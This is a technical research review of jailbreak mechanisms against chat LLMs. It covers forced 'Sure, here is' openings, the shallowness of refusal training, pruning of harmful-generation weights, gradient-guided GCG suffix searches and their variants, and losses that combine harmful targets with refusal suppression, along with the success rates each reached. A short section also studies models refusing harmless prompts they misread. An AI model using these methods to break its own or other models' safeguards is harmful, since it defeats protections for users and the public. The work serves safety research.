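Training changes the first words of a refusal more than the later ones because the derivative of a token's negative log-likelihood with respect to its own logit is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.05, the derivative has size 0.95 and training raises that word's probability strongly. If it gives a later word 0.98, the size is 0.02 and training barely changes it. Lyu and colleagues prove that this imbalance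 persists over many training steps if the steps are small enough, so the model's behaviour late in an answer stays close to the base model's.

The theorem assumes probabilities close to 1, but real ones are much lower. In Llama-2 7B and Llama-3.1 8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge this and present the measurement as support for a softer version of their assumption. But at 0.5 the derivative is still half its maximum, and a refusal has many more late tokens than early ones. The gradient argument probably explains part of the concentration, but I find the explanation based on missing training examples more convincing because it doesn't require the later tokens to be nearly certain.

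Their experiments also show that a short harmful passage placed inside a refusal can redirect the rest of the answer, even well after a safe opening. This succeeded more than 75% of the time on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma 2 9B. After Llama-2 received recovery training with harmful text only at the start of the answer, 25-token passages succeeded 3.8% of the time at the start and 18.4% in the middle. Training with passages in the middle reduced the success rate there to 2.7%. With extra training on ordinary refusals instead, harmful text at the start still succeeded 75.3% of the time. What the model has most recently begun to write seems to matter more than the opening, which matters so much in an ordinary answer because everything else follows from it.

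There is also evidence that the model can recognise harm better as a harmful answer goes on. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the template tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer. The activations at those tokens separated harmful from harmless text more clearly the later the tokens were inserted, and much better than the activations at the last token the model had written. So a model that continues a harmful answer may have the information it needs to stop but not use it.

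### Forced openings inside the model

In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) studied what happens to a model's activations when its answer has to begin with "Sure, here is". The main experiments used four chat models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 100% to 3%.

Harm could still be detected in the models' activations. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on activations, gave an average harm score of 0.975 to the requests that Qwen went on to answer, compared with 0.966 for requests it refused without the forced opening and 0.055 for harmless ones. Across the four models, the answered requests scored between 0.91 and 0.98. As Kwon points out, the forced opening couldn't have changed these scores, because the probe reads the last token of the prompt, which comes before the opening. But the scores do show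 that the models strongly represented these requests as harmful and complied anyway.

That representation still has some influence. With a weaker opening that didn't commit the model to helping, Qwen refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered 29. The harm score predicted which requests it would refuse, with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.72 depending on the layer.

Kwon used the same 70 requests to look for a direction that represents the decision to refuse. Since every request was harmful and had the same opening, the difference-in-means direction between refused and answered requests should reflect the decision and not the harm. This direction was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction (absolute cosine similarity 0.06), but it predicted the decision only weakly, with an AUC of 0.648 against 0.640 for the harm direction. The best single direction at any layer and any of the first four generated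 positions reached 0.727, while a probe that used the whole activation reached about 0.85. Under the full forced opening, steering along the decision direction restored no refusals at any strength.

This suggests the decision is spread over several directions, at least in the Qwen models. In SmolLM2, a small model that refused only 63% of harmful requests to begin with, one direction was enough. The failed steering is harder to interpret, because 70 requests give a noisy estimate of a direction with more than a thousand entries. The failure doesn't contradict Arditi and colleagues' finding that adding a refusal direction causes refusals, since they computed their direction from a different contrast and added it without a forced opening.

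### Restoring refusal after a forced opening

In one intervention, Kwon replaced the activation at the start of the answer with the average activation for harmful requests, and the model refused every time. Patching in the average activation for benign requests also restored refusal to 100%, at every layer, so the result doesn't show that the model had recovered its knowledge of the harm. The replacement broke the model's connection with the forced opening, and the model fell back on refusing.

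Adding only the harm direction to the activations of the answer had a smaller effect that did survive its control. It restored refusal for 48% of harmful requests, compared with 14% for random directions of the same length. In a related test that varied the position, adding it over the first half of the answer worked as well as adding it throughout, at 42% and 41%. Adding it over the second half at double strength restored only 6%, and adding it at a single token at the onset restored 9%. The critical part of the answer is therefore short, but longer than one token. (The first half here means the forced opening and roughly the next seven tokens.)

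Another experiment cut the attention from the early tokens of the answer to the forced opening. This raised refusals from 3% to 24%, whereas removing an equal amount of attention to other parts of the prompt gave a refusal rate of 1%. Cutting attention to the opening also reduced the share of answers with harmful content from 51% to 18%. In the base model, which has no safety training, the same cut reduced that share from 64% to 25%. The forced opening therefore seems to work mainly because the model continues the text it is given, as any language model does, rather than through a special mechanism that switches safety off.

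The content of the opening also affects the outcome. When the forced opening was a cheerful agreement to write a poem, none of the answers contained harmful procedures, compared with 47% under the attack. Agreement alone doesn't make a model carry out the harmful task, which is why the choice of target opening matters in a suffix search.

Kwon, an independent researcher working alone, detected refusals by matching phrases and ran most of the tests on very small models. Forcing the opening had less effect on Qwen2.5 7B, which still refused 24% of requests. The attention results are the most secure because the base-model comparison also held at 7 billion parameters.

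### A separate mechanism for harmful answers

If a model tends to continue what it has begun, something inside it must still be able to produce the harmful continuation. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the weights responsible. They gave every weight W a score based on the NLL, L, of harmful answers:

importance = W × ∂L/∂W

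Setting W to zero changes L by roughly minus this amount, so removing a weight with a large negative score would make harmful answers less likely. They selected the weights with the most negative scores, excluded any that also mattered for ordinary tasks, and set the rest to zero. This removed only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Qwen 2.5 32B. Pruning sharply reduced harmfulness in all three, even when the opening words of the answer were forced. The pruned models usually went back to refusing. When the researchers also disabled refusal, the models often produced incoherent text instead of usable harmful answers. Removing random weights of similar size, or the next weights on the list, did not have the same effect. General ability stayed largely intact, although the pruned models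 followed instructions less well and refused too often.

The weights that supported one kind of harm also supported others. For example, removing weights identified using malware requests greatly reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The researchers excluded requests that belonged to both the training and test categories, so overlapping examples don't explain the transfer.

Removing the weights for refusal left harmful generation largely intact, and vice versa. Pruned models could still explain why a request was harmful. Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples restored much of the harmful generation, so the pruning had disrupted the model's ability to produce these answers without erasing what it knew. Orgad and colleagues claim only that the weights are necessary for harmful generation, since a model that keeps only those weights doesn't work at all.

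This supports the idea that refusal training changes how an answer opens but leaves in place the mechanism that produces harmful answers. It also complicates the idea that training changes little else. The researchers could remove harmful generation from chat models with much less loss of general ability than from base models. In a series of OLMo 3 7B checkpoints with refusal disabled, they could do so only from the stage at which the model learned from preferences between answers. Alignment training had apparently reorganised the weights that produce harmful answers, even though forcing the opening could still elicit those answers.

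### Where this view departs from refusal suppression

The two views are compatible for an ordinary suffix attack. If the suffix weakens the refusal signal at the template tokens, a compliant first word becomes more likely, and the model's tendency to continue as it began could then explain the rest of the answer.

They conflict over whether a weaker signal at the template tokens is necessary. A forced opening comes after those tokens and cannot change them, so the refusal signal there stays at full strength. If that signal alone determined the outcome, the model would still refuse, but Kwon's models almost always complied, as the first-words view predicts.

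The projection on the harm direction at the start of the answer seems to track whatever text is at that position. Kwon found that it fell there from 2.80 to 0.22, which a defender of refusal suppression could cite as evidence that the signal falls later, at the tokens of the answer. But forcing the model to begin with an unrelated fun fact lowered the projection further, to −0.82.

Other results favour an explanation based on activations. Kwon averaged the activations early in ordinary refusals, subtracted the average under the forced opening, and added the difference during the attack. This restored 74% of refusals on new requests, while a random vector of the same length restored none. The opening "Sure, here is" was still present, so it does not decide the outcome by itself. However, the added vector came from refusals already under way, so it may have made the model continue as if it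 were already refusing. Wollschläger and colleagues' suffixes, which lowered the activation along a refusal direction, also show that a search can succeed without targeting a compliant opening.

Removing the suffix partway through an answer would distinguish the views more clearly. One could let the model generate the first ten tokens with the suffix in the prompt, then remove the suffix and recompute the activations, keeping those ten tokens. If the opening is enough, the model should continue the answer about as often without the suffix as with it. If the suffix has to keep suppressing refusal, the model should return to refusing more often once the suffix is removed. Qi and colleagues' recovery-trained model would be especially useful for this test, because it nearly always returns to refusing after a forced opening, yet some suffixes still work on it.

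## How far gradients guide the search for a suffix

The three views differ on what a successful suffix does to a model, and none of them covers how a search finds one. There are about 10⁴⁵ possible suffixes of 10 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000. GCG changes one token at a time, so each step has 320,000 possible swaps. Computing the loss for every swap would mean running the model 320,000 times, but a single gradient computation gives a rough estimate for all of them.

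The gradient estimates are good enough to produce a useful shortlist of token swaps, but they rank those swaps badly. Much of GCG's success seems to come from then running the model on a sample of the shortlist and keeping the swap with the lowest loss.

### The token gradient

Before the first layer, the model replaces each token with a vector called its embedding. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at one position in the suffix. Swapping token a for token b moves that embedding from eₐ to e_b, so the estimated effect is

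change in loss ≈ g · (e_b − eₐ)

The gradient gives a straight-line estimate of a token swap's effect, the same approximation that applies to activations. It holds only for small movements, but a swap moves the embedding the whole distance from one token to another at once, and the estimate becomes less reliable the further apart the two embeddings are. *Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) identifies this unreliability as a main reason why GCG needs so many attempts, originally about 256,000 runs of the model for each request.

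Suppose the embeddings have two entries, the gradient is (−1, 0), and the loss curves upwards by 0.8 in every direction. A movement δ then changes the loss by exactly

g · δ + ½ × 0.8 × ‖δ‖²

The table compares three possible swaps.

| Movement δ | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | −3.0 | +0.6 |
| (1.5, 2) | −1.5 | +1.0 |
| (1, 0) | −1.0 | −0.6 |

The gradient ranks (3, 0) first, but that swap overshoots the minimum and raises the loss. Only (1, 0), which the gradient ranks last, lowers it. A search that computes the exact loss for all three swaps still picks (1, 0), but one that shortlists only the top two never tries it, and both of the swaps it does try raise the loss.

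### Why the size of the gradient drops out

At a given position, eₐ is the same for every candidate, so GCG can rank candidates by g · e_b alone. Doubling g doubles every score and leaves the order unchanged. The exact check doesn't use the gradient. GCG also makes a separate shortlist for each position and chooses positions at random, so a larger gradient at one position doesn't lead it to try more replacements there.

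This is a serious problem for the simplest version of the steepness view. Unlikely text does have a large gradient, but the size of the gradient alone can't explain why the search succeeds.

The size of the gradient relative to the curvature could still matter. If the gradient in the example were (−2, 0) and the curvature stayed at 0.8, the three swaps would change the loss by −2.4, −0.5 and −1.6. The shortlist would be the same, but every swap on it would now lower the loss. If the curvature doubled as well, the changes would be twice those in the table, and the same two swaps would still raise the loss.

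A general rule follows from an assumption that Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, make when they analyse their own search method. If the curvature is never more than c, and θ is the angle between the movement and the downhill direction, a swap is certain to lower the loss when

‖δ‖ < 2 ‖g‖ cos θ / c

In the example, this allows a length of up to 2.5 straight downhill but only 1.5 in the direction of (1.5, 2), where cos θ is 0.6. So safety training could make a suffix search easier by increasing the slope more than the curvature. Gu and colleagues' measurements don't show whether it does.

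Some variants of GCG use the size of the gradient. They choose candidates at random, using the softmax function to give those with larger predicted improvements a higher probability. If two candidates have predicted loss reductions of 3 and 1, their probabilities are 88% and 12%. If the gradient is twice as large, the probabilities become 98% and 2%. In a test by Xu and colleagues, GCG succeeded 55% of the time with or without this change. Tan and colleagues tried a similar scheme on Llama 3.2 1B that also let the search occasionally accept a slightly worse suffix. At the better of two settings, the success rate measured by phrase matching rose from 68.7% to 73.6%, but the rate judged by GPT-4o hardly changed.

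Gradient size also matters when a search sums the losses for several requests, because a harmful target then gives more weight to requests the model still refuses. In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue that this weighting is weaker than it might seem. For example, if a target opening has 15 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.8, the opening's NLL is still about 3.3. The search therefore keeps trying to make the opening more likely, even if the model already answers the request.

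### How well the gradient ranks candidates

Li and colleagues tested how well the gradient ranks replacement tokens by running a search with a one-token suffix. At ten points during the search, they computed the exact loss for each of the 64 replacements that the gradient ranked highest. The correlation between the predicted and true rankings was 0.044, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. This means, roughly, that the gradient put a random pair of these tokens in the right order 51% or 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

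But all 64 tokens were already the highest-ranked by gradient in the whole vocabulary. The gradient could be good for excluding very poor tokens and still be bad for ordering the rest. Testing this would also require exact losses for a sample of the tokens excluded by the gradient ranking.

Li and colleagues then added a penalty for distance, so that a candidate far from the current token needed a better predicted change to rank highly. This raised the correlation to 0.285, or about 60% of pairs in the right order. With the rest of their method unchanged, it raised the success rate on Llama-2 7B from 59.2% to 66.0%. (Their success rate is an average of harmfulness scores from two model judges, using the best result from ten suffixes for each request, so it isn't comparable with a simple share of requests answered.)

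That is a modest gain for a much better ranking, probably because exact checks can make up for a poor ranking. Ordinary GCG rose from 58.2% to 65.5% when it checked eight times as many candidates at each step, while the improved method rose only from 66.0% to 67.2%, so a better ranking mainly saves computing time. The order within the shortlist also mattered little. With the penalty in place, always checking the top-ranked candidates gave 64.2%, and choosing from the shortlist at random gave 63.9%.

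Following the ranking closely can even lower the success rate. One version kept the distance penalty and the preference for highly ranked tokens, but allowed the search to check the same suffix more than once. It succeeded 42.2% of the time, far less often than ordinary GCG, probably because the search kept returning to the same few suffixes, which random choice would have helped it avoid.

*Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reported a different weakness in GCG, in how it chooses which position to change. Over 1,000 steps of the search, the most useful swaps usually replaced a token whose own score, g · eₐ, was positive. The straight-line estimate accounts for this, because a higher g · eₐ means a larger predicted improvement from replacing that token. The term doesn't affect the ranking at one position,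 but it differs between positions, and GCG ignores that difference by picking positions at random.

The researchers restricted swaps to positions with positive scores, and success on Llama-2 7B rose from 54% to 74% in their main results, although the paper's introduction gives 80%. The sign of a position's score is only a rough guide, since the predicted improvement also depends on the replacement token's score. The new method could also replace several tokens at once, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from choosing better positions.

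### Alignment and step size

Xu and colleagues criticise GCG's ranking for mixing up two things. The predicted improvement from a swap is

−g · δ = ‖g‖ ‖δ‖ cos θ

A candidate can therefore score well by moving in the right direction or by moving a long way. In the example, (1.5, 2) points 53 degrees away from the downhill direction but scores higher than (1, 0), which is aligned with it, because (1.5, 2) is two and a half times as long. Xu and colleagues first keep only the candidates best aligned with the downhill direction, then favour those with the largest predicted improvement.

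With the same objective as the softmax version of GCG, the new rule raised the success rate from 55% to 65% and reduced the average number of steps from 687 to 620. Every success rate in this comparison is a multiple of 5%, which suggests a test of about 20 requests, in which case the gain is two requests. Changing the objective had a much larger effect, raising the success rate to 100%.

Alignment also fails to correct the worst prediction in the example. The swap (3, 0) is perfectly aligned and has the largest predicted improvement, so the new rule would still rank it above (1, 0). Only a limit or penalty on distance would help. *Faster-GCG* tested Xu and colleagues' full method, including the changed objective, on five models. The method averaged 66.7%, compared with 65.8% for ordinary GCG. It scored about 11 points higher than ordinary GCG on Llama-2 7B and about 8 points lower on Llama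 3.1 8B.

### Predicted gradients and random suffixes

If the exact check corrects most of the gradient's errors, an approximate gradient should work almost as well as a true one. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, although their aim was to save time. They used examples from earlier searches to fit a linear formula that predicts the gradient from a hidden state partway through the model. They then ran GCG with predicted gradients instead of exact ones. The predictions affected only which tokens the search considered, and the search still used the exact loss to choose which swap to keep.

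They also tested predicted gradients in an attack that changes a prompt's embeddings directly. That attack takes ten steps along the gradient and doesn't have to land on real tokens or check a list of candidates. The table shows both attacks' success rates on HarmBench requests. The attacks used different subsets of the requests, so the useful comparison is between exact and predicted gradients within each attack.

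| Model | Embedding attack, exact | Embedding attack, predicted | GCG, exact | GCG, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 72.1% | 18.7% | 49.4% | 50.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 35.6% | 3.9% | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama-2 7B | 49.3% | 15.4% | 17.2% | 19.4% |

Predicted gradients ruined the embedding attack but made no clear difference to GCG. Errors accumulate in the embedding attack because the gradient alone determines each step, whereas GCG uses the gradient only to suggest candidates, and computing their exact loss seems to remove most of the damage. This is some of the best evidence that GCG doesn't need a precise gradient, though the researchers trained a separate predictor for each attack, and GCG's may have been more accurate.

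These results don't show that GCG could work without gradient information, because the predictor learned from exact gradients and so carries some of their information. Ciosek and colleagues also tested a baseline without gradients, attaching one random suffix to each request. This succeeded 5.9% of the time on Qwen2.5 and 8.1% on Llama-2. The search therefore raised the success rate greatly on Qwen2.5 but only about doubled it on Llama-2.

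As they acknowledge, the random suffixes also involved no search or exact loss check, so the comparison can't isolate the gradient's contribution. A better control would suggest replacement tokens at random, compute their exact losses and keep the best, with as many checks as GCG uses. If that worked nearly as well as GCG, the gradient would be adding little, but if it failed, the gradient's shortlist would be essential despite its poor ordering.

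Gradients aren't necessary for jailbreaks in general. PAIR, which uses a second language model to rewrite the request, averaged a 67.4% success rate on the five models tested in *Faster-GCG*, slightly more than ordinary GCG.

### One long search or many short ones

A gradient describes the loss only near the current suffix. GCG makes hundreds of local choices in a row, and picking the suffix with the lowest loss at one step may later lead to a suffix that the search can't improve.

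Xiao and colleagues therefore ran several short searches, chose the most promising suffixes and continued from those. They optimised the suffixes on Llama-2 7B and tested them on seven other models. For each of the three search methods they tried, several short searches did better on average than one long search with the same total number of steps. The benefit usually peaked at around ten short searches, since running more left fewer steps for improving the best suffixes.

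On Llama-2 itself, their full method raised GCG's success rate from 43.7% to 78.7%. Not all of this gain came from the shorter searches, because they also changed how they chose between suffixes. They gave extra weight to the requests with the highest losses and favoured suffixes that brought many requests below a loss threshold, rather than looking only at the average loss. They chose twice, first to decide which searches to continue and then to pick the final suffix. Using the new criteria only for the first choice gave a success rate of 55.0%, and using them only for the second gave 65.2%. They did not test short searches with the old criterion for both choices, so the effect of the short searches alone is unknown.

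There are two other reasons for caution. The prompts asked the model to begin with the target opening, so the optimised string didn't have to produce it unaided. The standard deviations in one appendix table are placeholders, according to its caption. Still, the results fit the other evidence that a single path of greedy choices often misses better suffixes.

### Features upstream of refusal

Researchers can compute a gradient from an activation's projection on the refusal direction instead of from a target text. This gradient indicates which changes earlier in the network would strengthen or weaken refusal. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, a forum post about a short research project, did this for Gemma 2 2B. The researchers computed the gradient of the projection at layer 15, at the last token of the template, with respect to the activations at layer 5. They then used a sparse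 autoencoder to find which features at layer 5 pointed most strongly along the gradient.

They used three harmless prompts that the model answered but that seemed borderline. For a prompt about a strategy for hugging someone, the top features concerned sexual content, sexual violence and domination, while the features that pointed most strongly in the opposite direction concerned greetings, farewells and friendly gestures. The top features included death and infectious disease for a prompt about testing a new bacterium in a laboratory, and scams and concealment for one about getting a client to pay for a service.

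When the researchers added one of the top features to the prompt's activations, the model refused, and the wording of the refusal usually matched the feature. With the scam feature added, the model answered the question about payment by declining to explain how to scam people. Randomly chosen features had less effect on the projection. This is good evidence that the features found with the gradient can cause refusal, and that a model may refuse a harmless request because it has misread it.

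The refusal's wording is weaker evidence than the refusal itself. A commenter on the post points out that a model often begins to refuse before it produces a reason, so the stated reason may not reflect what caused the refusal. The researchers acknowledge that they chose layer 5 arbitrarily and wrote the three prompts by hand.

The study suggests that a gradient can identify meaningful causes of refusal inside a model, but these would be harder to use in a suffix search. The researchers could move an activation in any direction, whereas a suffix can only produce the activations that real tokens produce. A suffix also can't change the features at the request's tokens, because those tokens come before it. Suffix searches usually start from a prompt the model already refuses, and the researchers suspect that the gradient would be less informative there because the refusal signal may have levelled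 off.

### Success by model size

Tan and colleagues conclude from their 2025 tests that GCG becomes less effective as models get larger. They suggest that larger models have more complicated loss landscapes, in which the search gets stuck more easily, but they didn't measure the landscapes.

Three models from three families can't establish a trend with size, because they also differ in training data and safety training. The table lists their results, as judged by GPT-4o, alongside results for ordinary GCG from two studies of more recent models. Those two studies used requests from JailbreakBench, while Tan and colleagues used AdvBench. A dash means the study didn't report a rate for that model.

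| Model | Tan and colleagues | *Faster-GCG* | Ciosek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 62.6% | – | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 39.9% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5 3B | – | – | 60.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | – | 47.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | – | 80.6% | – |
| Qwen3.5 4B | – | 77.9% | – |
| Llama-2 7B | – | 58.2% | 21.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | 64.5% | – |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 4.0% | – | – |

The newer results show no trend with size. Three models with about 4 billion parameters range from 47.7% to 80.6% in one study. Qwen3.5, the newest model, released in February 2026, was much easier to attack than Qwen3. The two studies also report completely different results for Qwen3 4B. They used different search budgets and judges, and either difference could affect the results more than model size does.

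A fairer test uses models of different sizes from the same family. In the published HarmBench rates that Arditi and colleagues used for comparison, GCG succeeded about as often on Llama-2 70B as on Llama-2 7B.

The low rate on GPT-OSS 20B may have more to do with reasoning. That model writes out its reasoning before it answers, which gives it more opportunity to recognise a harmful request. The experiments in *Faster-GCG* include a useful comparison, because Qwen3.5 4B can run with or without this reasoning. Ordinary GCG scored 77.9% without it and only 30.5% with it, on a model of the same size. (The target text differed slightly, since the compliant opening had to come after the reasoning.)

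The kind of request also matters. Tan and colleagues tested the same three models on harmful requests for computer code, and the success rates were 66.1%, 63.4% and 12.3% when GPT-4o was the judge. The gap between the two smaller models almost disappeared, and the rate on GPT-OSS tripled. With phrase matching as the judge, the two smaller models still differed by 12 points (92.7% and 80.6%), so the apparent effect of size depends partly on how success is judged.

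## Harmful targets against refusal targets

Any search over token swaps needs a loss to rank the results. GCG's loss is the NLL of a compliant opening, so it pushes the model towards a particular kind of answer. An attacker could instead push the model away from refusing, either by making the text of a refusal less likely or by lowering the projection on the refusal direction. Pushing towards compliance and pushing away from refusal have produced quite different results, even though they sound equivalent.

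In two studies, attacks became much more successful when researchers combined a harmful target with a push away from refusal. Pushing away from refusal without a harmful target often produces answers that neither refuse nor help. Gu and colleagues compared harmful text with refusal text most directly, but their result is hard to interpret because it isn't clear which way they pushed.

### The comparison inside the model

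Gu and colleagues computed a gradient from a short target text, rescaled it to the length of the activation, and added it at one layer. They tested two targets, the opening of a harmful answer and a one-sentence refusal. The table gives success rates on 100 harmful requests at the most vulnerable layer, and the share of requests for which at least one layer worked.

| Model | Best layer, harmful text | Best layer, refusal text | Any layer, harmful text | Any layer, refusal text |
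|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, base | 73% | 47% | 100% | 76% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, chat | 74% | 28% | 100% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 64% | 47% | 99% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 82% | 49% | 99% | 83% |

The harmful text did better on every model. Gu and colleagues think safety training gives the gradient of harmful text a stronger bias away from the model's safety constraints. Since the rescaling removes the gradient's size, any such bias would have to be in its direction.

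Safety training can't explain the whole gap, because much of it is already present in the base models. At the best layer, the harmful text leads by 26 points on Qwen's base model and 46 on its chat model, and by 17 and 33 points on Llama's. Chat training might have added the other 20 points for Qwen and 16 for Llama. With 100 requests per rate, the standard error of each increase would be about 9 points if the four rates behind it came from separate samples. The error is probably somewhat smaller because the rates come from the same requests, but two pairs of models are still limited evidence.

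The gap also widened for different reasons on Llama and Qwen. On Llama, chat training made the harmful text more effective and hardly changed the effectiveness of the refusal text, as Gu and colleagues' explanation predicts. On Qwen, it hardly changed the effectiveness of the harmful text, but success with the refusal text fell from 47% to 28%.

The refusal text did worse than random noise. Noise of the same length had a higher any-layer rate on all four models, by 7 to 20 points, and a higher best-layer rate on all but the Llama chat model. On that model, the refusal text led by 49% to 41%, but noise averaged 54% over three random seeds, so the exception may be due to chance. An explanation therefore has to cover both why the refusal text made the attack worse and why the harmful text made it better.

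### Which way the step points

The attack is based on the fast gradient sign method, an attack on image classifiers. That method computes the loss on the correct label and adds the sign of its gradient to the image, which raises the loss and pushes the classifier away from that label. To push the classifier towards a chosen wrong label, an attacker would compute the loss on the wrong label and subtract the sign of its gradient.

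Gu and colleagues replaced the correct answer with a harmful one but kept the plus sign. Both their formula and the algorithm in their appendix add the gradient, whatever the target text is. (The algorithm omits the step that keeps only the signs of the gradient's entries, but it still rescales the result.) In their introduction, they describe the gradient attack as raising the NLL of the model's original response. Adding the gradient would raise that NLL if the target text were the refusal, but not if it were the harmful answer.

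On a literal reading, the experiment pushed away from both texts, so the harmful text could have worked only because the steps were too long for the slope to predict their effect.

If the experiment actually subtracted the gradient, it made both target texts more likely, so one condition pushed the model towards a harmful answer and the other towards a refusal. The result would then be unsurprising, and we would expect a push towards refusal to do worse than noise. Such a push might still break some refusals, because a disturbance as large as the activation itself can do damage in almost any direction.

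It would be more interesting to compare pushing towards harm with pushing away from refusal, but that requires opposite signs for the two texts, and neither the formula nor the algorithm changes the sign. The results would also fit this reading, because Gu and colleagues told their judge to count irrelevant or nonsensical answers as safe, so a push away from refusal that produced gibberish could easily score below noise.

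The paper does not make clear which of these the researchers did, and the results are consistent with more than one of them. Finding out would require checking the code they released. Until the sign is known, the experiment is not good evidence that aiming for a harmful answer works better than making a refusal less likely.

### Why moving away from refusal may not lead to harm

Even without that experiment, we have reason to expect a harmful target to work better than a refusal target, because making a refusal less likely doesn't necessarily make compliance more likely. The model may instead repeat itself, change the subject or produce nonsense.

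Suppose a model refuses a harmful request with probability 0.990, gives a useless answer with probability 0.009 and complies with probability 0.001. Each outcome has its own logit. To make compliance more likely, an attacker moves the logits for complying, refusing and giving a useless answer in the direction

(0.999, −0.990, −0.009)

To make a refusal less likely, the attacker moves them in the direction

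(0.001, −0.010, 0.009)

The table shows the probabilities after one step of length 6 in each direction.

| | Refuses | Useless answer | Complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 99.0% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Compliance made more likely | 15% | 9% | 75% |
| Refusal made less likely | 2% | 97% | 0.3% |

The step away from refusal raises the logits of a useless answer and of compliance in proportion to how likely each already is. A useless answer starts out nine times as likely as compliance, so its logit rises nine times as much. Phrase matching would score this step higher than the step towards compliance, because 98% of the answers no longer refuse, compared with 85%. A judge that checks for harmful content would score the step away from refusal at 0.3% and the step towards compliance at 75%.

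These numbers are invented, and a suffix can't move logits this freely. The outcome also depends on what the model is most likely to do when it doesn't refuse. If it would most likely comply, optimising the suffix to make refusal less likely could work nearly as well as optimising it towards a harmful target.

### Adding refusal suppression to a harmful target

An attacker doesn't have to choose between the two. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Say No*, kept GCG's search and its compliant opening but added a penalty for likely refusals:

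loss = NLL of the compliant opening + α × refusal penalty

The penalty applies to a list of stock refusal phrases at many positions in the answer. Zhou and colleagues argue that refusals are easier to target than harmful answers because refusals vary less.

They had to choose the form of the penalty with care. If q is the probability of a refusal, the obvious way to reduce it is to minimise log q. But log q has no lower limit, so this term could dominate the loss. Its gradient is also weakest when the model is nearly certain to refuse, which is when the search needs it most. Zhou and colleagues therefore used what is called an unlikelihood loss:

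−log(1 − q)

In the three-outcome example, where q is 0.99, the gradient of this loss is 99 times as large as that of log q, but it points in the same direction, so it still favours useless answers over compliance. The push towards a harmful answer has to come from the compliant opening in the other half of the loss. If the model could only comply or refuse, 1 − q would be the probability of complying, and the refusal penalty would equal the NLL of complying.

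The table compares ordinary GCG with the combined loss on five models, as judged by the HarmBench classifier. The researchers optimised the suffixes on AdvBench requests and tested them on three collections.

| Model | AdvBench, GCG / combined | JailbreakBench, GCG / combined | MaliciousInstruct, GCG / combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 13B | 53% / 64% | 49% / 62% | 51% / 72% |
| Llama-3 8B | 59% / 62% | 51% / 65% | 34% / 69% |
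| Llama-3.1 8B | 40% / 61% | 37% / 66% | 32% / 47% |
| Qwen2 7B | 65% / 77% | 64% / 82% | 71% / 88% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56% / 71% | 61% / 67% | 88% / 93% |

The combined loss did better in all 15 comparisons, by 3 to 35 points. It increased the average running time on Llama-2 7B by less than 1%.

Refusal suppression may not account for all of the improvement, because Zhou and colleagues also changed the harmful half of the loss. They gave more weight to the early tokens because an opening can have a low average NLL even when its first token is unlikely. For example, a ten-token opening averages about 0.5 per token if its first token has a probability of 0.01 and the others 0.95 each, and also if every token has a probability of 0.6. The model begins with the intended token 1% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second.

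(The formula they print would not do this. It multiplies each token's probability by a fixed weight, and taking the logarithm turns those weights into a constant that has no effect on the search. They presumably applied the weights to the log-probabilities instead.)

The only runs of the reweighted loss without the refusal penalty were part of a test on two other models, and the results are plotted without numerical values. It is therefore hard to say how much of the improvement in the table came from suppressing refusals.

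Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, combined a harmful target with an activation objective. Their loss, called IRIS, is

(1 − β) × NLL of a harmful answer + β × Σ (projection on the refusal direction)²

The sum covers every layer at the last token of the prompt. Because the projections are squared, the search would minimise the sum by bringing them to zero, much as directional ablation does, and making them negative would not reduce it further.

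A separate suffix was optimised on Llama-3 for each of 50 AdvBench requests, and Llama Guard 2 judged the answers. Ordinary GCG succeeded on one request (2%), while IRIS succeeded on 58%. The IRIS suffixes also transferred much better to other models than the GCG suffixes did. Success rose from 12% to 82% on Vicuna and from 8% to 90% on one version of Mistral 7B, but only from 0% to 8% on Llama-2.

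Huang and colleagues tested five values of β, from 0, where the loss contains only the harmful target, to 1, where it contains only the activation objective. A mixture did best, which suggests that each part contributed something the other lacked. The best β doesn't measure how much each part mattered, though, because the NLL and the squared projections are in different units.

The activation objective also improved AutoDAN, an attack that evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm, so the benefit isn't limited to GCG's way of proposing tokens. For prompts optimised on Llama-3, the objective raised the success rate from 56% to 76% on GPT-4o and from 14% to 52% on GPT-4.

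Adding a reward for moving away from refusal doesn't always help this much. When Ball, Hasrati and colleagues added one to GCG, attacks succeeded only slightly more often. Their reward used a single measurement of the projection, whereas IRIS covers every layer and also changes the target text, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

### Which harmful text to aim for

Huang and colleagues also replaced GCG's stock opening with the answer the model gives when they ablate its refusal direction. This raised success on Llama-3 from 50% to 58%, a gain of four requests out of 50, possibly because the new target is closer to what the model would write if it complied.

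*AdvPrefix* (2025) selects openings that already have a low NLL under the model and that usually lead to a harmful answer when the model has to begin with them. Replacing GCG's standard openings with these raised GCG's success rate on Llama-3 from 14% to 80%.

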